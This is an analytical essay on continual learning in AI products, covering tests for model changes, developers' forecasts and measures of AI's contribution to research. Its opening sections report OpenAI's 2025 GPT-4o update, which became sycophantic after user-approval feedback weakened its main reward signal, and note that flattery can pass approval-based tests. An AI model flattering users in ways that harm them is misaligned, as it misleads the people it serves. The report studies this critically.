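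OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. Training would then make flattery more likely, even though each answer's scores on the two signals stayed the same.

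The thumbs data probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says only, as an "early assessment," that each change may have played a part. It doesn't report training the same update without the thumbs data, which would have been the obvious way to check. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

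OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. This is a problem for the argument that real users will expose a model's faults. If a model learns to please people in a way that harms them, it will score better on a test of whether people are pleased. Programmers have some protection because bad code may fail to run, but relationship advice often has no such check.

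By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. A developer releasing a new version every five hours could have released nine more in the two days OpenAI took to recognise the problem.

The episode is also good evidence that a product's weights can change while its name stays the same. By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. It hadn't proactively announced the April one because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, but checking whether it does requires an independent way to detect changes.

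### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

Most of what users experience as learning in these assistants comes from saved information rather than new weights. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, and that Claude Code's "auto memory" takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Claude also keeps information from chats in a separate database, according to Transformer.

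This is the usual arrangement across the industry, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026). A company can also use feedback to improve the software around a model, for example by choosing a better model for each task or retrieving more useful documents.

A single conversation can add to a product's memory and also provide training data for later models. If a user tells ChatGPT that she prefers short answers and gives a long one a thumbs-down, ChatGPT may save her preference as a note and use it the next day. OpenAI may also use her rating, along with millions of others, to train a later version for all users. Deleting the note would remove her preference from ChatGPT's memory but would not undo any training on her rating.

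### Detecting a change in the model

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. It is usually easiest to run through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the model. The developer may replace the model without changing the model name used in those requests.

One method is to ask the same question many times, save the answers, and repeat the exercise later with the same settings. A question with many acceptable answers works well, such as a request to name an animal. Suppose the model answers "otter" in 90 of 300 trials in June and in 60 of 300 in July, a fall from 30% to 20%. If nothing had changed, the standard error of the difference would be

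√(0.25 × 0.75 × 2 / 300) ≈ 0.035

where 0.25 is the overall share of otters. The observed gap of 0.10 is about 2.8 standard errors, which luck would produce about once in 200 comparisons. A tester who tries 200 different questions should expect roughly one gap that large even from an unchanged model, so the result needs repeating on fresh answers.

Some APIs also return the probability of each token, which makes small changes much easier to find. Suppose repeated requests on one day give the first token of "otter" a log-probability between −1.20 and −1.22, and a week later the figure is −1.35, a fall in probability from about 30% to 26%. A few requests are enough to show this, because the change is far larger than the variation among the first day's requests. A tester counting answers instead would need about 2,000 on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the same change.

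Neither method identifies the cause of a change. A provider might have rounded the weights to save memory, changed its hidden instructions or sent the request to another model. In its emergency fix to GPT-4o, OpenAI first changed the model's instructions and then restored the old weights, and a black-box test could have registered both steps as changes. Cursor's Auto setting also complicates testing because it chooses the model for the user. A stable result doesn't rule out an update, since a small update about contracts may barely affect a test that uses the names of animals.

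Questions about recent events can help show whether a product has been trained on newer material. Suppose a tester turns off web search and asks 40 four-choice questions about each month's less predictable events, such as the results of minor elections. In September, the product correctly answers 80% of the questions about events up to May, and about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, for each later month. If it scores 75% on the July questions in December, its developer has probably trained it on newer material. This is better evidence than the model's answer when asked for its knowledge cutoff, because the developer can put a date in the model's instructions. But the model could have learned the July results from news reports, so the test doesn't show that it learned anything from its users.

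### A test with invented facts

To find out whether a product learns facts from its users, a tester can give it facts that exist nowhere else. For example, the harbour museum in the invented town of Osterlund might keep its spare keys in a blue teapot. A matching fact might concern a railway museum in another invented town, with its keys in a cello case. The test would work like this:

1. Write 100 matched pairs of facts and toss a coin to decide which fact in each pair to use.
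2. Tell the product those 100 facts from one account, and keep the other 100 secret.
3. Wait for a later version of the model.
4. Open a fresh account, turn off memory and web search, and ask a four-choice question about each of the 200 facts.

Each question might offer the teapot, the cello case and two other hiding places in random order. If the model has learned nothing, it should score equally well on the two sets, at about 25% unless some answers are easier to guess. The secret facts control for that, because the coin toss makes an easy answer equally likely to end up in either set.

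With 100 questions in each set and a 25% chance of guessing each answer, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.061

If only luck were at work, the gap would fall within 12 percentage points in either direction (1.96 standard errors) about 95% of the time. If the product scored 40% on the facts it was told and 25% on the secret ones, the 15-point gap would be hard to attribute to luck. If it scored 31% and 25%, the six-point gap could easily be luck.

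Such a test is better at finding strong learning than weak learning. If the model has retained a share r of the facts and guesses the rest, its expected score is r + 0.25(1 − r), which exceeds chance by 0.75r. A model that remembers ten of the 100 facts would have an expected advantage of only 7.5 points, and the test would detect it about one time in four. The model would have to remember about 23 facts for the test to have an 80% chance of success. More facts make the test more sensitive:

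| Facts in each set | Gap needed to exclude luck | Share of facts retained that would produce this gap on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 points | 16% |
| 400 | 6 points | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.8 points | 5% |

O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples worked much better than repeated statements, so the tester should state each fact in several ways and use it in ordinary requests. The tester should also spread the facts over many conversations, because a developer may select whole conversations for training, and 100 facts in one chat would then all be included or all be left out. If the product shows token probabilities, the tester can also use them to look for traces of facts that the model doesn't give as answers.

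Account settings can determine the test's outcome in advance. In ChatGPT Business, for example, OpenAI doesn't train on workspace data by default. According to the Cursor forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, Privacy Mode keeps a user's Grok Bot data out of training by Cursor and its model providers, and a team's setting applies to all its members. The account that supplies the facts must therefore allow training. The facts must also stay off the public web, where a developer could collect them.

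### How to read the result

A clear positive result would show that information had passed from one user's account to another's. The developer might have trained the shared weights on the conversations, but a shared database or a fault that exposed one customer's notes to another could produce the same answers. Near-perfect recall within minutes would suggest a database, while partial recall that began with a new version would suggest training. Neither pattern would be conclusive without information from the developer.

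Even if training caused a positive result, that wouldn't establish continual learning in the full sense. The developer might have included the conversations in one ordinary training run, and the test doesn't measure whether the model lost older abilities. A positive result would also reveal a serious privacy problem, since a product that repeats one user's invented facts to strangers might also repeat real secrets.

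This gives developers a strong reason to prevent a positive result. Before they train on conversations, they may remove names, unusual claims and anything that only one user has mentioned. Such a filter would easily catch a hundred strange statements about museum keys. The model could still learn from the rest of the data, for instance how to explain a tax form better.

The test would probably also miss pooled learning. Tab is one of the few products whose maker has explained how it learns from use. Its reward depends on whether people accept its suggestions, and 100 invented facts would be lost among its 400 million daily requests. Its maker could release a new version every two hours, and Tab could still score 25% on both sets of questions. GPT-4o might also have failed the test in April 2025, because a thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer but doesn't teach the model a new fact,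 such as where a museum keeps its keys.

A negative result therefore rules out only strong, lasting recall of one user's facts in the version tested. The developer may still be saving the conversations to train a future model. It may also have an internal model that learns every day from its own staff, which no test of a public product could detect.

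## What developers have said, and what their research and products show

Tests of released products don't cover models that a company hasn't released. For the most ambitious claims, outsiders have little to go on except developers' statements, which they can compare with the companies' published research and products.

Some developers' statements have no public evidence supporting or contradicting them. The lack of evidence doesn't show that a statement is false, and it counts against the statement only to the extent that a true one would have produced public evidence by now.

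### Zuckerberg on systems that improve themselves

On 30 July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that over the previous few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable".

The letter doesn't name a system or give a measurement, so even modest results would make its claim accurate. It would be true if a Meta model had trained on its own answers after they were checked, or if an assistant had written some of the training code for the next model. Other groups had already published work of both kinds, including *Absolute Zero* and AlphaEvolve, so Meta had probably seen something similar in its own systems.

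Meta's published research doesn't make clear what Zuckerberg meant. Three months after the letter, researchers at Meta and Berkeley described sparse memory fine-tuning, but people designed that method, and it teaches a model facts. As of December 2026, his remark remains plausible in its weakest sense. There is no public evidence for the stronger reading that each improvement speeds up the next, and Zuckerberg didn't claim that.

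### Amodei on whether continual learning is hard

On the same day, the Big Technology podcast released an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The host read him podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that the lack of continual learning is a "huge, huge problem" for language models. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Amodei answered that "we already have maybe some evidence" that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". He expected it to "fall to scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things".

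Transformer quotes Amodei as saying "We have some evidence", and dates the remark to August. The quote leaves out his "maybe", which is an important qualification. Amodei didn't say what the evidence was, or whether "we" meant Anthropic or the whole field.

He did give reasons for optimism. Two years earlier, he said, reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle, but reinforcement learning overcame it once models could write down their working. He suggested that a similar approach might work for continual learning, with an inner loop in which an agent learns during one task and an outer loop in which it learns across many. This is a reasonable research idea, but reinforcement learning worked well for mathematics and code partly because a computer can check the answers. Lessons from ordinary use often can't be checked this way, which weakens the comparison with reasoning. Kongsilp's simulated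 shop assistant, for example, got worse when its judge was unreliable.

Amodei also argued that context could fill many of the gaps, and that nothing prevented a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. That is about 130 million tokens, at roughly three words to every four tokens. According to Transformer, the longest contexts available in January 2026 held one to two million tokens, which is less than a sixtieth of that length.

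By February 2026, Amodei was more definite, telling Patel there was "a good chance that in the next year or two, we also solve" the problem of getting a single model to learn on the job. He added that existing methods would get most of the way there without it. When Patel objected that models get worse as their context fills up, he replied that developers may train a model on short contexts and then offer it with longer ones. He called longer context an engineering problem, not a research problem.

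The deadline for this forecast falls between February 2027 and February 2028, so it is too early to judge. It will also be hard to judge later, because one of the ideas he listed for solving continual learning was to make the context longer. Anthropic could therefore claim success without changing a model's weights after release.

In a separate prediction, Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation, as quoted in Lockwood's notes on the essay. This prediction and OpenAI's later claim to have an automated research intern are both about AI doing research. Either could be true even if every released model still had fixed weights.

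### Douglas's forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the forecast that is easiest to date when he said in December 2025 that "probably continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" the following year. Later accounts also dropped his qualification. Transformer calls the statement an explicit prediction and leaves out the "probably", as does gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). The post traces the remark to the No Priors podcast and quotes someone calling it the most consequential statement from inside a lab since Amodei's on the timing of advanced AI.

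By early December 2026, Douglas's year was nearly over, and there was no public evidence that Anthropic or anyone else had a frontier model whose weights kept learning from use without serious forgetting. In October, Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), a Chinese report on another podcast, summarised what Douglas and his colleague Nicholas Marwell considered the main developments. Douglas said that 18 months earlier he had written code line by line, and that a model could now work alone for a day or two, like a junior member of the team. Continual learning isn't among the report's four main points, but this is weak evidence because the host may not have asked about it.

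The lack of an announcement is limited evidence that a lab has no new method, because companies often use a model for months before they release it. Patel pointed out in August 2026 that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally since February but released it to the public only in June. A method that Anthropic finished in the autumn might therefore not become public until 2027.

Suppose someone gave the forecast a 30% chance at the start of 2026. Suppose they also thought that a company with a solution would have a 50% chance of showing it publicly by December. After hearing nothing, they should lower their estimate to

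(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18

So the silence should make them more doubtful, but it doesn't refute the forecast. If the chance of a public showing were 90%, the estimate would fall to about 4%.

The bigger problem is that Douglas didn't define "satisfying". Claude Code already keeps notes on its users' preferences, and Claude Opus 5.5 has improved at a board game by practising and keeping notes. Someone who thinks notes are enough could call the forecast half right, but nobody has shown that a frontier model meets the full definition of continual learning.

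### Google and Nested Learning

Google's case is different because the company published its method, Nested Learning. Google researchers called it a "robust foundation" in November 2025. To be one, it has to work in much larger models, and its gains have to last beyond one session.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* quotes Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI at IBM, saying that Google's method might lead to "genuinely personalized models". He also said that Google's results didn't resolve forgetting, and that companies rely on fixed weights to build trust, because what worked yesterday should work today. Goodhart isn't a neutral judge, since IBM sells its own AI models, but the Google paper's lead author had similar doubts about how far the method went.

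A year later, the "foundation" claim looks reasonable as a description of a research programme. The team published the "sleep" method in October 2026. There is much less evidence about products. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, notes that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had mentioned that the company could build Titans into future Gemini models. It also says that no frontier model had this kind of learning in its weights. No public evidence has emerged since then that Gemini has it.

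Google sells a way to change Gemini's behaviour through added weights. Transformer reports that customers of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building commercial applications, can adapt Gemini with LoRA, a technique older than Nested Learning. A company that notices its Gemini has learned its filing rules would therefore have no reason to credit Nested Learning.

### Companies founded on a new way of learning

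Several smaller companies have made continual learning their main goal. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Transformer reports that on Patel's podcast in November 2025, he agreed that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. He compared the system he hopes to build to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who starts out knowing little and learns a job such as programming or medicine.

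Under this new definition, a superintelligence wouldn't need to know every job at release, but it would have to learn any of them quickly and safely while already at work. Sutskever was describing an aim, so there is no result to verify. Nothing public shows how close the company is to achieving it.

Core Automation believes new learning algorithms will replace large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to Sacra's *Continual Learning to Replace Pretraining*, a page of investor research. The company plans to start in its own laboratory, where agents would review papers, set up experiments and fix bugs. To succeed, it would need a new algorithm that outperforms the methods on which larger companies spend billions, and it would have to do this before those companies could copy the algorithm.

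On its page about Core Automation, Sacra describes systems that improve while people use them. But it also says human feedback goes into "the next system version", which any developer can do with ordinary training. To show something new, Core Automation would need to publish results comparing a system that learned during a month of research with the same system after that learning is removed. Sacra's page contains no such comparison.

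Engram has a closer link to published work because its co-founder Jessy Lin led the sparse memory experiment. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, she and Dan Biderman propose putting a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. The published experiment makes the idea credible, but doesn't show that Engram's product uses this method or that it works better than giving a strong model the same documents to read.

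A claim can also go beyond the method behind it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously. The algorithm, which Sutton and his colleagues published in 2024, regularly resets a small share of a network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning. The experiments mainly addressed this ability, called plasticity, whereas forgetting is a failure of stability, the ability to retain what was already learned. The same ideas may help with both, but the published result isn't a cure for forgetting in a large language model.

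### Indirect signs of a research programme

When a company says little about what it is working on, outsiders look for other clues. These can show that the company is interested in a problem, but they are much less useful for judging how close it is to a solution.

Research papers are the most informative, because they describe a method that others can try. However, companies choose what to publish. They may release an idea because it has little commercial value, and keep quiet about one that gives them an advantage. In the July 2025 interview, Amodei said that Anthropic doesn't talk much externally about why Claude is so good at code. If the company keeps those methods private, outsiders can infer almost nothing from the absence of an Anthropic paper on continual learning.

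Patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after its first filing, so one filed on the day of Amodei's interview would appear around the end of January 2027. An application doesn't show that the method works at scale or that the company will use it. A developer that wants to keep a training method secret may prefer not to file, since a patent has to explain the invention.

Job advertisements appear sooner, but they describe what a company wants rather than what it has. A "continual learning" researcher might be hired to change a model's weights or to improve a note-taking feature. The company could even be hiring because it is stuck.

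Hiring a famous researcher is similarly limited evidence. In May 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #169* that Andrej Karpathy had joined Anthropic "explicitly to do recursive self-improvement". Hiring a founding member of OpenAI for this work suggests that it matters to Anthropic. But seven months earlier, Karpathy had listed continual learning among the problems that would take about a decade to work through. His move doesn't show that he changed his mind, and someone can help AI do research without solving continual learning.

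The title of a conference talk can suggest more progress than the talk claims. One keynote at CoLLAS 2025, a conference on lifelong learning, was titled *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025). The abstract says only that agents which learn continually "may soon" be in wide use, and the talk is about how to test and align them. Researchers can usefully prepare for a technology before it exists, so the talk isn't evidence that anyone has built such agents.

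In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel observed that developers were paying a supply chain of companies for practice environments, which teach AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job. The argument is weaker than it looks, because teaching a common skill once costs less than having every copy of a model learn it separately, and a company might spend heavily on practice environments while another of its teams worked on continual learning.

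Release dates are another clue of the same kind. Patel argued in August 2026 that if models learned mainly from deployment, companies would feel pressure to release their best models early, because each month of delay would give competitors an extra month of experience. Anthropic's four-month wait with Mythos suggests it felt little of this pressure. But a company may delay a release for safety reasons, and a model can still gain experience in the meantime if the company's own staff use it.

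### The dispute over what "solved" means

Some researchers expect longer contexts and better notes to provide most of what people want from continual learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from how people learn. He argues that models are already very good at picking up what matters from their context and that products can give them far more context, though he doesn't think models will learn in the same way as people.

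Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, came round to a similar view in February 2026 after using new coding agents. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it searched his earlier work. It could find, for instance, that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months before, and account for it in the new plan. Ball said he struggled to see how this differed from learning on the job.

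In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz also questions the value of learning on the fly if "the model resets every two months". A company would have to teach each new model the same lessons again or keep using an older one, whereas a text file of lessons works with the new model on its first day. In the same month, he predicted that skills and context would be "plenty good enough", and that this would be clear within the year.

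Samuel Hammond, an economist, also expects models to learn mostly through context, but he allows a larger role for changes to the weights. As a model reads, it builds up a stored internal state that affects its later answers, and Hammond compares this to a fast, temporary change in its weights. He suggests that attempts at continual learning will involve compressing this state into a small lasting update, checking the updated model against the old one, and starting the next session with an empty context. He doubts there is much to gain from this while companies keep releasing smarter models every few months, and he warns that it raises privacy problems.

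Patel thinks notes will never be enough for whole jobs. In a podcast, Patel compares relying on them to a way of teaching the saxophone in which a beginner tries once and fails, and somebody writes down what went wrong. The next beginner reads the notes and tries to play, so nobody ever practises, however good the notes become.

In their February interview, Amodei said that unfamiliarity with a company's code isn't high on the list of complaints he sees about Claude Code. Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code serves as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his own view, arguing that a model that reads the code learns in its context what takes a new programmer six months to learn. That may hold for programming, but a video editor's sense of what an audience likes usually isn't written down.

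*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which Patel published in June 2026, also argues that models have to learn some kinds of work from a few attempts in the real world. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task in identical conditions, but they can't all run the same election campaign. Patel estimates that 30–50% of a developer's computing power goes into serving users, and says almost none of the experience gained from serving them improves the model. He thinks storing lessons in a model's weights compresses them, which helps the model apply them more generally.

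Patel overstates how much of that experience goes unused. Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions, and OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT to train GPT-4o. But both companies pool many people's feedback into one shared model. Neither has shown a model that gets better at a particular person's job over several months, which is what Patel wants.

The experiments so far give each side some support, depending on what the model has to learn. O'Neill and colleagues found that their model did far better with a fact in its prompt than after learning a series of facts in its weights. Fallah and colleagues tested a skill, obeying rules under pressure, and found that training helped their model much more than examples in its context did. Both studies used small models, and a frontier model would probably get more out of the examples. Still, distinguishing between facts and skills seems more useful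 than asking whether context is "enough" in general.

People also disagree about which systems count. Shibhansh Dohare, who researches continual learning, told Transformer that many people who post about AI are thinking only of language models, while many academics include robots, which meet a far wider range of situations. Bing Liu's standard is stricter still because it requires a system to collect its own training data, so a company could meet Mowshowitz's standard years before it met Liu's.

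These differences make the published forecasts hard to compare:

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Continual learning "solved in a satisfying way" | By the end of 2026, probably |
| Amodei | A single model that learns on the job | February 2027 to February 2028, "a good chance" |
| Amodei | An AI video editor as good as a person after six months in the job | February 2027 to February 2029, about even odds |
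| Kokotajlo | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | The same as Kokotajlo | Even odds by 2032 |
| Karpathy | Continual learning and several other weaknesses fixed | About 2035 |

Most of the apparent six-year gap between Douglas's and Patel's forecasts could come from differences in what they are forecasting. Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, used the same description of what they were forecasting, so their disagreement is real. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up research once it codes better than any human, so ideas that seem to belong to 2032 would arrive a few years sooner. His forecast for continual learning therefore depends on self-improvement.

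The video editor is the best test in the table. Patel could give a human editor and an AI the same six months of feedback and have viewers compare their work without knowing who made it. To separate learning from initial skill, he could also include the same AI with its memory wiped. This would measure learning whether the AI stored what it learned in notes or in its weights.

### A small survey of safety researchers

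People who study the risks of continual learning don't agree about its future either. A 2026 series of essays on the subject includes survey answers from nine AI safety researchers. Seven of them estimated the chance that agents that learn continually will be in widespread use within three years. Five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. But four of the six who answered another question thought the first AI capable of doing most of the world's jobs would more likely than not learn continually.

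These figures are a poor guide to what experts in general believe. With seven answers, one person changing their mind moves the result by 14 percentage points. The respondents weren't a random sample, most work on safety rather than on building continual learners, and the organisers called the survey "fairly low-effort". On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 points apart.

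The comments are more useful than the averages because they show how much the answers depend on the survey's wording. In two comments, respondents objected that the survey's definition seemed to require changes to weights and would exclude a model that writes skills for itself. One respondent put the chance of widespread use at 40%, but would have said about 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another thought continual learning might be much closer than the organisers imagined, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot through common code and skill files.

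## What developers measure about their own research

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much AI contributes to their work. Some figures measure how much work AI does, some estimate how much faster staff work, and some track how quickly the models improve. These measures are easy to confuse, but a company can hand most of its programming to AI without its models improving much faster.

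### The share of code that AI writes

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Any such percentage depends on how the code is counted. *AI in software engineering at Google*, a June 2024 company blog post, divides the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total number they accepted or typed by hand. If a programmer types 40 characters and accepts 60, the AI's share is 60%, even if the only difficult decision was in the code the programmer typed.

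Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a much higher share, with Claude writing over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, has analysed what this increase means for research.

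The two Anthropic figures are hard to reconcile. If AI wrote 80% of eight times the old volume of code, people would be writing 1.6 times as much as before (0.2 × 8), yet Kwa notes that they now write very little by hand. The true share is probably well above 80%, unless some AI-written code is counted as human-written. Neither figure includes the time people spend explaining a task to Claude and checking the result.

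### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The R&D Automation Index covers research work as well as code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D as of August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads". Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index would be too high if those models overrate AI work. To measure this error, people could rate a random sample without seeing the models' ratings.

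Claude's share of tasks can also rise because the total number of tasks has grown. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and Claude leads one of them. Claude then makes small tasks take so little effort that the team adds 34 more, all led by Claude. If every task counts equally, Claude's share is now 35 out of 134, or 26%, although people still lead the same 99 tasks as before. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the number of tasks as well as the share, and some measure of how much each task matters.

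Anthropic's system cards also report a more controlled test, in which a model must speed up a program that trains a small language model. The score is the old running time divided by the new one, so cutting an hour to three minutes scores 20. Scores are comparable across models because every model starts from the same program. But a program written for a test may allow easy speedups that engineers found long ago in the company's real training code. The model is also given the goal and an exact score, the conditions under which agents did well in the alignment experiment.

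### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction, but it means that agents didn't complete every "successful" task on their own. For example, if agents attempted 100 such tasks and succeeded at 60, but needed help with 33 of those, they completed only 27 alone. OpenAI's definition also leaves out choosing the research question,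 which the agents failed at in the NeurIPS experiment.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of real internal work show AI completing far shorter tasks than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. He finds that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's benchmark trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, would predict. Real tasks are a better guide to usefulness than benchmark problems, but they can change over time. If staff give agents messier jobs as the agents improve, progress will look slower than it is. Naam adds that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

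### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much more they get done with AI than without it. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the answers for two models from early 2026. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports later answers, which METR collected from informal Slack polls and interviews.

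| Model that staff were using | Average self-reported output, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median), 2.5 times (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| Best unreleased model, autumn 2026 | About 12 times |

These are large claims if taken literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one reading of the third-largest figure, Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI assistance if its technical staff instead did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely. According to Todd, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the true gain at that point was about 1.6 times.

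Todd points out that the people who use AI most are also the most likely to answer the survey. In a separate survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the respondents. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report based partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

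The best evidence that people misjudge their own gains from AI comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025. METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. At those rates, a task that normally takes 100 minutes would take about 120 with AI, but the developers would think it had taken about 80.

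The trial shows that sincere, skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Those developers were using much weaker models, and some had little experience with AI tools, so their slowdown doesn't show that AI slows Anthropic down today. METR later couldn't repeat the experiment because too many developers were unwilling to work without AI.

### Why ten times faster coding isn't ten times faster research

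Suppose a research project takes ten hours, half of it coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes half an hour and the rest still takes five hours, so the project takes 5.5 hours and runs about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if coding is a share f of the work and becomes s times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If coding is half of the work (f = 0.5) and becomes ten times faster (s = 10), the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the overall speed. If coding were 80% of the work, the same tenfold gain would give an overall speedup of about 3.6.

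This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same projects in the same way. They may not, because cheap code can replace other work. A researcher who once thought hard about which two experiments to run might now run twenty. Kwa allows for this by starting from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produced. In his simplest model,

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5, code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, then research output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

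Kwa argues that the eightfold increase rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, free coding would let researchers spend all their time on the other half. They could then do twice as many projects, and would have a use for only twice as much code. His estimate also changes surprisingly little with different assumptions about how easily code replaces other work:

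| How easily code replaces other work | Implied coding speed-up | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Easily (elasticity 3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The overall gain is similar whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, coding must have become extremely fast for staff to produce so much code, and that speed frees a lot of their time for other work. If it is a good substitute, staff spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the amount of code.

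The weak point is the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old. Code written with AI is often longer. In METR's trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without access to AI added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it, although the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Kwa then accounts for AI helping most with low-stakes code, which lowers the gain in research output to between 1.8 and 2.1 times.

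People are also tempted to write code they don't need when it takes little effort. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. If code at Anthropic is 1.5 times as long as it used to be and half of it is nearly worthless, the useful increase is only about 2.7-fold, and the simple model gives a gain of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with him. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its staff divide their time and how much of the new code they keep using.

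### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if researchers work 2.8 times as fast, their models won't improve 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Greenblatt:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Here each term is a multiple of its former level. With the same number of chips, multiplying labour by 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research requires multiplying labour by about 3.5.

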